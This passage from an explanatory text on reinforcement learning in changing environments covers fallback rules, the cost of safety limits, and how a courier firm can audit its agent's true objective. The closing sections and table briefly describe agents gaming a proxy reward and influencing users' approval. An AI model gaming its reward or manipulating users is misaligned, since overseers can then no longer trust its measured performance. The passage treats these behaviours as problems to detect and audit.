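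A fallback is a simple, trusted rule that takes over when the agent gets into trouble. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to decide how long to wait before sending a duplicate of a slow request to another server. Duplicates can shorten delays, but they add load. Whenever any server's queue exceeded 50 requests, the fallback stopped all duplicates until every queue was below 3. The wide gap between these thresholds should prevent control from switching back and forth. However, the agent learns little about its own choices under heavy load, because the fallback usually controls the duplicates then.

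Hamadanian and colleagues also limited exploration to one phase for each new kind of workload and trained a separate policy for each kind. A detector identified the kind of workload from the rate and size of requests. In a simulation with real request traffic that changed slowly, this method reduced the 95th-percentile delay by 22% on average compared with a single policy. A general-purpose change detector did no better than the single policy because the traffic was too noisy for it. Exploring only once preserves performance when an old workload returns, but the agent will adapt slowly if the detector mistakes a new workload for an old one.

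In a second system, for streaming video, Hamadanian and colleagues expanded the agent's control in stages. At first it made only decisions in which a mistake could not spoil playback, and the rest followed a simple rule. The agent gradually took over riskier decisions after learning about them from experience constructed from the known behaviour of the video buffer. The courier firm could similarly start its agent on orders that have an hour to spare. This would delay the agent's learning about urgent orders, and a small trial can't show effects that appear only at full scale, such as couriers crowding the same pick-up points.

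### What safety limits cost

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) measured the drawbacks of such restrictions by comparing three versions of an agent in the same motorway task.

| Safety limits | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| Adapted to current and forecast traffic | 1.6 | 109.7 |

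Fixed limits prevented 97% of violations but reduced the reward by a third. Adaptive limits prevented two thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by another 8%. However, the adaptive version read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer them. The adaptive version also needs at least one safe action to fall back on, which may not exist in fast traffic.

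The adjustment-speed method tightens its limits in advance if the forecast change is larger than any the agent has recovered from before. It reduced the early violation rate from 6.9% to 4.4%, but Tomashevskiy doesn't report how much reward the agent lost as a result.

That omission matters because an agent can look safe by achieving almost nothing. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to do a changing series of household tasks without tipping a coffee mug that was in the way. A standard safe-learning method succeeded in 85% of attempts, but its violations spiked when the task changed, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. A method that protected old skills and penalised tipping reduced the total violation cost by 64%, but succeeded in only 14% of attempts. Designers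 should therefore report task success alongside violations, and count violations separately for the period just after each change.

### Auditing the true objective

After release, the firm should track both the proxy reward and an audited measure of the true objective, and it should never use the audited measure for training. Auditors for the invented courier firm could check a random sample of orders and count a delivery as satisfactory if it arrived on time, intact and at the right door. If this score became part of the reward, the agent would learn to raise it, and the firm would lose its independent check.

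Using the audit to choose between versions causes a milder form of the same problem. If the firm audited 680 deliveries for each of 20 equally good versions, luck alone would make the winner's score about 2 percentage points too high on average. The firm should audit the winner again on new deliveries.

The size of the audit depends on the smallest fall the firm needs to detect. Suppose 90% of deliveries are normally satisfactory, and the firm wants to detect a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). The number of audited deliveries needed in each of the two periods is

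n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a fall to 80% takes about 200 deliveries per period, but detecting a fall to 88% takes about 3,800. A cumulative-sum alarm on the audit results can give earlier warning of a large fall.

The formula assumes that deliveries are independent. If the firm audits 100 deliveries a day and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.01, it needs to audit about twice as many deliveries in total as the formula gives.

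An agent that adapts quickly can change its policy before this audit is finished. Suppose it updates its policy every 300 deliveries. Even if auditors checked every delivery, a sample of 680 would span more than two versions. If they checked one in ten, the sample would take 6,800 deliveries to collect, or about a week at 1,000 a day, and would span about 23 versions. The result would be an average over those versions, and the agent could replace a harmful version after auditors had checked only 30 of its deliveries.

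The firm could freeze the policy for a week at a time, but the agent would then respond late to roadworks. A compromise is to let the agent keep adjusting the policy as long as it differs only slightly from the last audited version. Larger changes would have to wait for a new audit.

Comparing one week with the next mixes the effects of the policy with those of weather and demand. The firm could alternate between the current policy and the last audited version every few hours, as Lyft did in its tests. If only the current policy does worse than before, the firm should return to the audited version. If both do worse, the city has probably changed.

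The audit can go out of date too, so the firm should regularly ask customers what they now consider satisfactory.

The table gives the first cause to investigate for each pattern, though several causes can occur together.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy and the audit score both fall, under the current policy and the last audited one | Environmental change | Compare the results of the same action in the same state before and after the fall |
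| Recovery takes longer after each change, although the changes are no larger | Lost plasticity, or too little exploration | In a simulator, restore exploration in a copy of the agent, then compare the agent with a fresh network |
| The proxy rises while the audit score falls | Reward hacking | Read a random sample of runs as well as the highest-scoring ones, and compare logged deliveries with what customers received |
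| The proxy and the audit score hold steady, but complaints rise | An outdated objective | Ask current customers to judge a sample of old comparisons again, and revise the audit checklist |
| Approval rises among long-standing customers but not new ones, while the service stays the same | Influence on users | Ask both groups to rate the same service, and check whether dissatisfied customers have left |
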